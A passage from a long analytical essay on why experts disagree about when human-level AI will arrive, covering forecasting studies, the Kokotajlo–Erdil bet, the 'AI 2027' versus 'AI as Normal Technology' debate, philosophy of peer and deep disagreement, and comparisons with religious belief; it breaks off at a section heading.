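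Another explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. No single question accounted for more than a small part of the gap between the median pairs, but the institute didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. As with Maya and Oskar's three signs, a combination might move people much further than any one event. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% also can't expect to be persuaded, because if he saw more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, his present estimate would already have to be higher than 0.1%.

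The evidence is stronger for the explanation that the groups have different expectations about the long run, as in the 405-year gap. The fourth explanation is that they hold different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight. These two explanations are compatible, since a person who assumes that change is slow will naturally give later dates. But the study was designed to test questions about 2030, and its evidence about worldviews is mostly remarks participants made along the way. That evidence can't show whether a participant's outlook led to her forecast or she adopted the outlook to fit the forecast.

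### When one's own side changes its mind

For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster came to give AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance, up from 0.4% in 2022. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, halved their estimates of the risk. In that case, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%.

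The median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change if those researchers changed their minds. That made the question of whether they would do so the worst of the 2030 questions for bringing forecasts together. Experts on either side probably won't switch, so on average the answer would move the median pair's forecasts about 10% further apart.

This looks like good evidence for the critics' fourth premise, that people's positions follow their group. Rosenberg and colleagues think a more charitable interpretation is more likely. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something important, and you would probably find it convincing too. Both interpretations predict the same survey answers. To separate them, researchers could show some participants the new evidence without saying who found it persuasive, and tell others only that their peers had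 changed their minds. People who follow the evidence would respond strongly to the first message, while people who follow their group would respond mainly to the second.

In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Ajeya Cotra says that she now defers heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. Her dates had become much earlier, mainly because AI was improving at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. AI agents were still useless to her personally, but she relied on her social circle's view that this didn't matter much. She trusted those engineers because they combined an understanding of the arguments with practical experience. She trusted staff at AI companies less, even though they have more experience, because some of them had wrongly predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. Her deference therefore depends on conditions that the people she trusts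 could fail to meet.

### What people say would change their minds

A question in a small 2025 survey did much better than the replication question. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress, defined as *effective compute* growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it. If developers use twice as much computing power and need half as much as before to get the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

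The specialists' median probability for this acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that evaluations had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so about four-fifths of the gap disappeared. Assuming that AI did well on day-long research tasks made little difference, because many forecasters already expected this by 2027.

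This result isn't directly comparable with the 5% reduction for Blake and Yael, because that figure averages over both possible answers, whereas the survey shows only what would happen if AI passed the month-long test. The specialists also hardly changed their forecasts, which is odd because doing a month of research better than a person ought to make rapid acceleration more likely. With eight people in a group, one or two unusual answers may be responsible.

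The superforecasters and specialists agreed about how fast AI would advance but not about its effects. The survey also asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5% for all four, and the specialists' were above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress would speed up threefold or tenfold. The specialists generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and many of them expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided about whether the acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, and they doubted that AGI would change energy use that much.

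All these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to news they haven't had, and there is some evidence that they don't. In the 2023 study, concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, and then several of them lowered their estimates because politicians had started paying attention. In the discussion in *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo described a scenario in stages, and he, Cotra and Ege Erdil each said how likely AGI would be once the world reached a given stage. A few years later, Kokotajlo judged that AI had roughly reached stage four, in which millions of people treat it as a co-worker. A commenter pointed out that their earlier figures implied a chance of AGI within the next two and a half years of about 90% for Kokotajlo, 75% for Cotra and 30% for Erdil, and guessed that all three would now give lower numbers. They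 may have had good reasons, such as AI still being unable to learn continually from its work, as it could in the scenario. But if people can add such reasons afterwards, a crux agreed in advance settles less than it seemed to.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil, three years on

Kokotajlo and Erdil have disagreed about timelines in public since 2023, when their medians for the automation of remote work were 36 years apart. Around that time they agreed on a possible test. Kokotajlo had many ideas for experiments on AI models but didn't write code. He thought that within four years AI could probably do the work of the engineers he needed, and by his account, Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15. If AI could do this within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it couldn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

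This is a much better crux for timelines than anything in the 2023 study, because Kokotajlo and Erdil made different near-term predictions and agreed on what each outcome would mean. The deadline is about a year away. Some staff at AI companies already delegate all their coding to AI, so events have favored Kokotajlo's prediction, although he and Erdil could still disagree about how much help counts as replacing an engineer.

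Erdil first cut his estimate from 40 years to 30, saying that progress had been faster than he expected and that AI companies' revenue had particularly impressed him. He did not cite Kokotajlo's arguments as a reason for this change. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, more than twenty years earlier than the date he gave in 2023, though the two dates may not refer to exactly the same milestone.

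That date comes from Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode of 27 November in which the two met again. Dwarkesh Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on far more than he had thought they would. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

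Erdil traced the difference to the *software-only singularity*, an intelligence explosion that needs no extra computing power or real data because AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use what already exists. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thought the evidence for this was too weak to make it likely in the next three years. Kokotajlo, who still expected AI to automate AI research in 2027, thought progress would then probably speed up a lot.

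Patel reports that the two men don't see this as a huge difference in probability, and the arithmetic supports them. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50%, an intelligence explosion before 2029 would favour his view by 2.5 to 1, and the absence of one would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. Either result would matter, but neither would be very strong evidence against the losing forecast.

Erdil also made two predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple physical jobs at about human speed. These predictions will be easy to check, but they can't do much to support Erdil's forecast over Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year and so presumably expects both to come true. If they do, that will count mainly against people who expect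 slow progress, and if they fail, that will count more against Kokotajlo's forecast than Erdil's.

Kokotajlo has run longer exercises in which people write out the future they expect and then discuss it. Participants found these valuable, but said that having to write a scenario helped them more than discussing it.

### Should an equal's disagreement move you?

Philosophers also ask whether people should change their minds when they meet informed opponents. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One makes each share $43 and the other makes it $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, because neither has a reason to believe that the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defends a general version of this view. Before hearing the answers, each friend would have said that if they disagreed,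 they were equally likely to be right. Learning that they do disagree gives neither a reason to favour his own answer.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* takes a similar position, that people who disagree should consider that they might be wrong and adjust their views to account for others' differing opinions. Opponents who met the conditions of Aumann's theorem would end up agreeing, but few real opponents meet them.

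Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference gives too little weight to the evidence the two people started with. Suppose two friends add up a restaurant bill and one forgets the wine. Kelly thinks the friend who read the receipt correctly is entitled to change their answer less, because the receipt supports it. Splitting the difference can also leave people far from what the evidence supports, which Kelly's view avoids. If two people badly misread the evidence and give 70% and 90%, they would settle on 80% even if the evidence supports only 20%. But Kelly's view is hard to apply, because the friend who forgot the wine feels just as sure as the one who remembered it, and neither can tell whether they reasoned well.

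Someone who accepts Elga's view still has to choose how to average the two estimates. The ordinary average of the two groups' starting estimates, 0.1% and 25%, is about 12.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues used when combining forecasts of the crux, gives about 1.8%. Neither group moved close to either figure. The choice of method matters less for Kokotajlo and Erdil, because 50% and 20% average to 35% by the first method and 33% by the second. If each regarded the other as his equal and ignored everybody else's opinion, both should estimate about a third.

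Both sides of the philosophical argument assume that the people involved are equals, but that is often in dispute. If one friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole table spent, the other can safely conclude that his friend has miscalculated. Elga himself argues that in complicated moral and political disputes, opponents disagree about so many connected questions that neither has reason to count the other as an equal. The sceptics and the concerned group were in that position, because each thought the other relied on the wrong kind of evidence. They would have needed to settle that before deciding how much to defer to each other.

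One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade people with an excellent forecasting record, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. But most of the sceptics' record concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress even more than the specialists did.

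Two people can still be equally good judges of one question but not of another. A sceptic might accept that Kokotajlo is at least as good as he is at predicting what AI will do next year, but give him no special authority on how quickly hospitals and governments will change. The sceptic should then move his forecasts for 2027 a long way towards Kokotajlo's, and perhaps his forecasts for 2045 only a little.

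## The argument that rival worldviews drive the dispute

A sceptic who trusts Kokotajlo's forecasts about next year's models but not about hospitals has a general view of how quickly societies change. The critics' fourth premise is partly about such views. If people's positions follow their outlook, news about AI may never bring them to agree. Outlook does seem to explain much of the disagreement about dates several decades away. But an outlook usually implies something about the near future too, and people have used theirs to make testable predictions, at least one of which now looks likely to fail.

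### Two camps

Fisher and Severini divide people who predict AI's effect on society into transformationalists and sceptics, and each camp into a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a *singularity*, when technological progress becomes almost infinitely fast, and wrote that people could be surer that it would happen than how. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that every technology levels off eventually, but argues that the next one always improves faster, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He traces this pattern from the Big Bang to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. Weak transformationalists, such as Nick Bostrom, think only that the transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible.

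Weak sceptics also fit curves to history, but they expect the curves to flatten. Theodore Modis, who believes he has probably fitted more S-shaped growth curves than anyone else, argues that everything that grows under competition meets a limit. Strong sceptics distrust any forecast based on such curves. The philosopher Margaret Boden called herself a sceptic about long-term thinking of this kind, and the economist Daron Acemoglu refused to look more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's economic effects in 2024.

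Fisher and Severini suspect that the strong transformationalist view has also influenced evidence that looks neutral. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters ran themselves. If this had made the date much too early, surveys of a wider group should give later dates. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, did give a later date, 2061, but its most recent one gives 2042.

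### Three questions without proofs

Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who predicts AI's long-run effects must take a position on non-biological intelligence, on how far ahead to predict, and on the path of progress. They write that the available positions "are not liable to scientific proof". That may be true, but evidence can still favour one position over another.

The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn argued that something about biology might be essential to intelligence. If they are right, no machine will ever be intelligent. But the usual milestones concern what AI can do, so AI could still reach them even if Searle is right.

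Part of this question is about ability, though. Fisher and Severini mention the *frame problem*, the question of how a system can tell which facts are relevant to a situation without an endless list of rules. If AI can't overcome it, models should keep doing badly at work like the GDPx assignment, where they have to find a few important facts among about 2,000 files. Acemoglu made the related argument in 2024 that where there is no good information about the right outcome, AI mostly learns from what people do in similar circumstances and so won't outperform them. AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't refute him, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. He would be wrong if AI became clearly better than the best human managers at running a company.

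Earlier forecasts also bear on the second question. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction doubled at regular intervals, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%, though Modis had warned that his forecast was only notional. Adams expected too much growth and Modis too little, which gives some support to Boden's caution. However, caution about the long run applies less and less to the earliest forecasts as their dates approach, so someone who sensibly declines to predict 2060 can still be asked about 2029. Acemoglu's ten-year period runs to 2034, and both Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg expect AGI before then.

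For the third question, Fisher and Severini picture a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that hold them back. In their picture, progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster and accelerates towards a singularity if innovations do. People can estimate both rates. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity, the progress produced by a given amount of research, was halving about every 13 years. Research effort therefore has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. If AI adds effort faster than that, progress should speed up, at least until something other than effort runs short.

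METR tried to measure this at one company, Anthropic. The result favours acceleration over the next few years but provides little evidence about 2050, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth. Even Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. That is a factual disagreement, though it may take decades to settle.

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive can also change when it arrives. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first. A forecast of 2030 might then attract investment that brings AGI forward from 2040. This makes it harder to treat forecasts as independent of what they predict. But belief can't make an unworkable method work, and observers can still see whether the investment is producing progress.

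Fisher and Severini show which assumptions people could disagree about, mainly by reading what prominent thinkers have written. Neither they nor the 2023 adversarial collaboration measured how much of the spread in forecasts those assumptions explain.

### Worldviews as bundles

Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat AI as an ordinary technology, give a more detailed account of why outlooks are hard to change. They set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. "Normal" is slightly misleading, since they count electricity as a normal technology too. They mainly object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

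In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods and predictions, and possibly values. Each part supports the others, so people who hold the worldview find it almost too obvious to state. For instance, the *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, gets no scenario, and thinks the theory is incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other worldview, because so much depends on what people and institutions decide to do.

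The two sides also disagree about which events should change people's minds. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged. They found this strange because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly. They said that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept their view. In other words, they think a typical model release is about equally likely under either worldview, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

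Other kinds of evidence could still count against Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, which depends heavily on how fast organisations adopt AI. If insurers, for example, rebuilt their whole business around AI agents within two years of the agents becoming good enough, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding a project called HAL to detect when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They accept that their claims about non-technical barriers will face a much harder test once agents reach that level.

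They also argue that there is hardly any middle ground between their worldview and that of *AI 2027*. The two worldviews rest on different causal claims, so a person who borrows from both may contradict herself. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about almost everything.

This is a good argument against a theory that mixes incompatible assumptions, but it doesn't apply to someone who is unsure which theory is right. Suppose Maya gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving each year, Oskar gives it 3%, and a third person thinks each is equally likely to have the right rate. Her median estimate is then a little over seven years, compared with about three for Maya and 23 for Oskar. She has divided her confidence between their theories without combining them or assuming that anything special happens in year seven, and she can shift that confidence as evidence comes in.

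### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He called the main disagreement "paradigmatic". He and his co-authors expect AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and they think the resulting models will overturn any list of things AI supposedly can't do.

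Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had mostly talked past them. Self-improvement is a crux for him but not for them, because they don't expect it to remove external obstacles such as slow institutions. Instead of answering him point by point, they proposed moderated conversations. They had taken part in eight to ten of these in the previous year, and both sides found it easier to ask stupid questions because the discussions were private and edited before publication.

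Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example of the two sides talking past each other is a disagreement about how much better than people AI could be. Computers beat people at chess because fast calculation gives them a decisive advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like that, and they made testable predictions about two. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

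Alexander answered that humans evolved on the African savanna, where survival didn't depend on a good Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. He saw no reason to think evolution had stopped at the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that human ability depends far more on tools and training than on biology. They also think some error in any forecast is unavoidable, and that a well-trained team already gets close to that minimum.

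The two sides disagree about why people are good at forecasting, but they can score a forecasting contest without settling that.

### Persuasion and forecasting in 2026

Recent evidence goes against the persuasion prediction. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

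Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they were talking about persuading people to act against their own interests, and that a donor may be glad to have given. They wouldn't be making up this condition after the fact, since their prediction included it from the start. But they had offered persuasion as an example of a task where AI has little room to surpass trained people, and there turned out to be plenty of room. Although their exact prediction may still hold, the broader claim behind it is now much harder to believe, at least for persuasion.

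The forecasting prediction has held up better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model in its continuing comparison, ForecastBench, though the trend suggested that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Matching superforecasters would not refute the prediction, which was that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. To refute it, AI would have to clearly beat good teams on enough geopolitical questions to rule out luck.

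The prediction could also become untestable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that advances in AI will often improve human forecasters as well. If the human team may consult the strongest available model, it can copy the model's answers, and then AI can never clearly beat it. The original prediction allowed only "simple automated tools", and it can still be shown to be wrong as long as both sides keep to that wording.

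Kokotajlo's record is mixed in a different way. In 2021 he wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects were, overall, not even right in direction. Kokotajlo conceded the point about social effects in a discussion with one of them. The essay therefore supports part of each worldview, since he was right that AI would advance quickly and they are right that its effects on society are hard to foresee. This is some evidence against treating a worldview as a single bundle, because the parts of a bundle would tend to be right or wrong together.

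### Common ground, and a new position

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual economic growth. But all five agreed that AI's economic effect would be comparable to the internet's, and that AI might keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. They also agreed that nobody yet knew how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They supported independent audits, more openness from developers, and measures to stop AI from improving itself without anyone watching.

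Some of this is agreement about policy, which people can reach for different reasons. The statement about 2029 is more useful for judging when human-level AI will arrive. It means that the failures sceptics point out today are compatible with both worldviews, so neither side can count them as evidence against the other.

A year later Narayanan and Kapoor had moved on the question of self-improvement. In their 2025 guide they had written that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and explained that they rarely discussed it because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make measuring progress towards it the first item on the research agenda of STABL, their new nonprofit. They write that they take it seriously and want early warning of it. (The essay came out five days after METR's report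 on Anthropic, but people don't found a research organisation in five days, so the report is unlikely to be the reason.)

Kapoor and colleagues haven't accepted the other side's forecast. They think that most tests of self-improvement use tasks with checkable answers, and that AI is falling further behind on open-ended ones. In their first test, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, Kapoor and colleagues will have evidence against their own expectations from a method they chose.

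Their main thesis has not changed. They expect the pace of society's transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology advances. They also want society to become more resilient instead of relying mainly on making AI models safe.

The new essay places this position on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. One corner holds those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, including many heads of AI companies and, surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics. The opposite corner holds people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. They probably always did, but the chart is in some tension with their earlier warning about mixing worldviews, because people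 who can hold either belief without the other can also revise one at a time.

In medicine, the obstacles could be measured. One side says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other says that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could safely shorten the trials, for example by testing some drugs in computer simulations. If approval times began to fall sharply, people who expect slow change would have to move some of their dates earlier.

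### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey Anthropic published in October 2026, seems at first to support the worldview explanation strongly. It compared the company's staff with American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults in August, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll that month.

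The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but had very different expectations for the future. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought existing systems could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would.

| What respondents expect | US adults or workers | Anthropic staff |
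|---|---|---|
| AI can carry out a scientific study by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work AI can do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will never manage a given task | 19% to 40%, depending on the task | 2% at most |

People who agree about the present but disagree about the future must differ over how the present leads to the future. They may differ in worldview, particularly over Fisher and Severini's third question. TecnoAndroid similarly notes that if access to better models explained the disagreement about the future, the two groups should also have disagreed about the present.

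However, employees who have tried unreleased models may know more about how fast AI is improving, even if they and the public give similar answers about current systems. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the researchers attribute the gap to different experience of AI, mainly because the two groups reason alike about jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. That link would probably differ between the groups if the employees had a completely different theory of how technology affects the economy.

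The survey gives a rough idea of how much experience matters. The average American worker expected AI to be able to do 28% of their job by 2030. Among those in computing, engineering and science who regularly used AI, the figure was 40%. Having a technical job and using AI regularly accounts for at most about a quarter of the gap between the average worker's 28% and the staff's 75%, since people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to start using it. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* mentions that employees also have larger budgets for AI tools. The rest of the gap could come from what staff see at work, the kind of person who applies for a job there, or their interest in the company's success, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

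The public's view also moved. When Morning Consult surveyed 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August. With samples that large, a five-point rise is very unlikely to be chance, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution that month, which may have contributed to the rise. People whose outlook fixed their answers would probably not change them that quickly.

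The comparison is also weaker evidence about the experts' dispute than the headline numbers suggest, because most of the public has never studied the question. Members of the LEAP panel, who include staff of AI companies, have studied it, and their answers hardly vary by occupation.

### Deep disagreement

Some disagreements may be beyond argument. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005), first published in 1985, makes the best-known case for this. Fogelin starts with a couple planning their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream won't melt. They can argue sensibly because they agree about so much else, including the local roads and that old fish is unpleasant. People who argue also need shared procedures for settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can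 look it up, but if one of them won't accept the record book, there is no point in continuing.

A disagreement is *deep*, in Fogelin's sense, when it comes from a clash between basic principles that people normally don't question. It need not be heated, and a dispute that lasts because someone is stubborn doesn't qualify. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and agreed on the facts. In his example, opponents of racial quotas assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Statistics about discrimination can't settle which assumption is right. Fogelin thought that no rational procedure could resolve such a dispute, which left only persuasion.

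Aikin and Talisse, in *Deep Disagreements*, reduce the argument to two premises. Successful argument requires a shared background of beliefs, values and procedures, and people in a deep disagreement have no such background. Philosophers have attacked the argument in several ways. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, replied that there was "no cause for alarm". Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, discusses a reply by Richard Feldman, who denies that basic principles are unusually hard to argue about. Feldman also thinks that suspending judgement can be a rational way to resolve a dispute. The person undecided between Maya and Oskar has done roughly that.

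*Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument* challenges the first premise, and its reply is the most useful one for a dispute about dates. The paper argues that people can have a productive argument without sharing any beliefs about the subject, as long as they share certain procedures and know how to follow them. On this view, Fogelin mistakenly thought shared beliefs were required because people whose beliefs are far apart find it harder to stick to the procedures.

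By this standard, the dispute about when human-level AI will arrive is mostly not deep. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agreed on a test and on which of them should change his mind under each result. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams have looked for indicators together and accept that some results would count against their views. The dispute also fails Fogelin's other condition, that appeals to fact make no difference. The AI Futures Project changed its dates within days of a single report, and Narayanan and Kapoor are now testing for something they used to think hardly worth discussing.

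The dispute comes closest to Fogelin's description where there is no reliable record to check, as with the current speed of AI adoption. But both sides would accept adoption figures as evidence, and better surveys could provide good ones. The disagreement about whether scenarios for 2045 are worth writing is harder to resolve because it concerns the procedure itself. It hardly affects forecasts for the next three years, which both sides are willing to discuss.

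The strong forms of Fisher and Severini's two camps may be an exception. Kurzweil thinks that accelerating progress is part of the purpose of the universe, while Boden thought that serious people should not make predictions like his. It is hard to imagine a procedure for judging long-range forecasts that both would have accepted. But Kurzweil gave a date, and anyone alive in 2050 can check it without sharing his view of the universe.

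## The comparison with religion and ideology

Ray Kurzweil's critics often accuse him of making a religious argument. Fisher and Severini report that when a documentary interviewer asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". In the rest of their fourth premise, the critics claim that people choose their dates for human-level AI out of loyalty, identity or a need for meaning. Some ideas about AI resemble religious ones, and some of the people who hold them form a close community. But people with religious-sounding ideas can still change their forecasts when evidence goes against them, and most of those who publish forecasts do. The comparison best fits people on either side who are certain, or who never name a result that would change their minds.

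### What the critics are comparing

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) finds the same elements in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In these books, the body makes people slow to learn and quick to forget, and then it dies. People will escape it by using technology to copy their minds into machines, where they will live forever in a virtual world. Moravec even expects future minds to resurrect the dead as simulations. As Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* explains, ancient apocalypses offered encouragement in hard times. They therefore resemble people's hopes for AI more closely than their fears.

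Geraci thinks the predictions matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence how the public receives robots and who pays for them. He doesn't argue that they are false. In Japan, for example, Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories first installed industrial robots, which Geraci connects with a tradition that finds the sacred in manufactured objects as well as natural ones. A country's religion may affect whether people welcome robots as saviours or as colleagues, but it isn't evidence of when robots will be able to do people's jobs. Most of the parallels also concern immortality, which none of the usual milestones requires. The LEAP definition of AGI includes a limit of five times the cost of human labour, which has no obvious religious parallel.

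Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to conspiracy theories. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters News' *At tech mag*, he describes how Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" His main objection is that the argument for AGI depends on treating intelligence as a commodity that more data or computing power will supply. Researchers can test that assumption by checking whether larger models keep learning to do new kinds of work. Conspiracy theorists also tend to treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up. Most arguments for early dates don't rely on this reasoning, but someone would come close if they took the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic as a sign of how alarming the hidden pages must be.

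Sceptics on internet forums focus on the community. They describe it as an insular subculture whose members encourage one another to predict ever shorter timelines and won't listen to even gentle criticism.

The critics make three separate claims: that the ideas resemble religious ones, that the community behaves like a sect, and that the beliefs don't change in response to evidence. The resemblance is not evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Sect-like behaviour can make surveys of forecasters misleading, because if fifty of them copy one admired colleague, the survey counts one opinion fifty times. Outsiders can correct for that by looking at the evidence themselves. Only the third claim, if true, would mean that evidence could never bring the two sides to agree.

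### Two kinds of belief

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen provides a way to test that claim. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), he argues that people use the word "belief" for two different attitudes. *Factual belief* is the attitude most people have towards what is in their fridge. *Religious credence* is part of a person's identity, and people can have it towards things that aren't religious in the usual sense.

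A factual belief guides behaviour in every setting where it is relevant. In one experiment Van Leeuwen describes, adults on a pretend picnic with children took a real bite out of modelling dough that stood for a biscuit. The children were startled, which suggests that they had believed throughout the game that it was dough. A credence, by contrast, can stop guiding behaviour when the setting changes. According to anthropologists he cites, the Vezo people of Madagascar believe in the power of their ancestors when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but in other contexts they treat death as the complete end of a person. A review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, gives the example of Jews who say at a Passover meal that God spared their firstborn sons but readily accept elsewhere that the story is historically false.

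Factual beliefs also give way to evidence. Van Leeuwen's *Do religious "beliefs" respond to evidence?* calls an attitude *evidentially vulnerable* if contrary evidence tends to extinguish it whether or not the person wants it to. Anyone who sees that the water cooler is empty stops believing that it is full. Van Leeuwen thinks religious credences are rarely vulnerable in this way, partly because a belief that survives contrary evidence is a good sign of loyalty to a group. When religious people cite evidence, he says, they are usually playing an "Evidence Game" that resembles make-believe. Someone who posts charts of AI progress could be doing the same. To find out, one would have to check whether she ever accepts a chart as evidence against her view.

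The same sentence can express a factual belief or a credence. In Van Leeuwen's example, a student in Cleveland may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine because he misread his textbook, while a committed Maoist holds the same view as a credence. Similarly, "AGI will arrive by 2030" could be a factual belief for one person and a credence for another, but the attitude doesn't determine whether the sentence is true.

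For forecasts, the test of evidence should be whether a probability moves in the right direction and by a reasonable amount, since one bad year shouldn't reduce it to zero. A person can also fail the test without being loyal to anything. *Religious credences as hinges* (2025) compares religious credences with what some philosophers call hinges, assumptions that people hold fixed while they investigate other things, such as that the world existed a hundred years ago. A historian who keeps assuming that societies change slowly, whatever the latest AI model can do, may be treating that assumption as a hinge.

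### The flood that did not come

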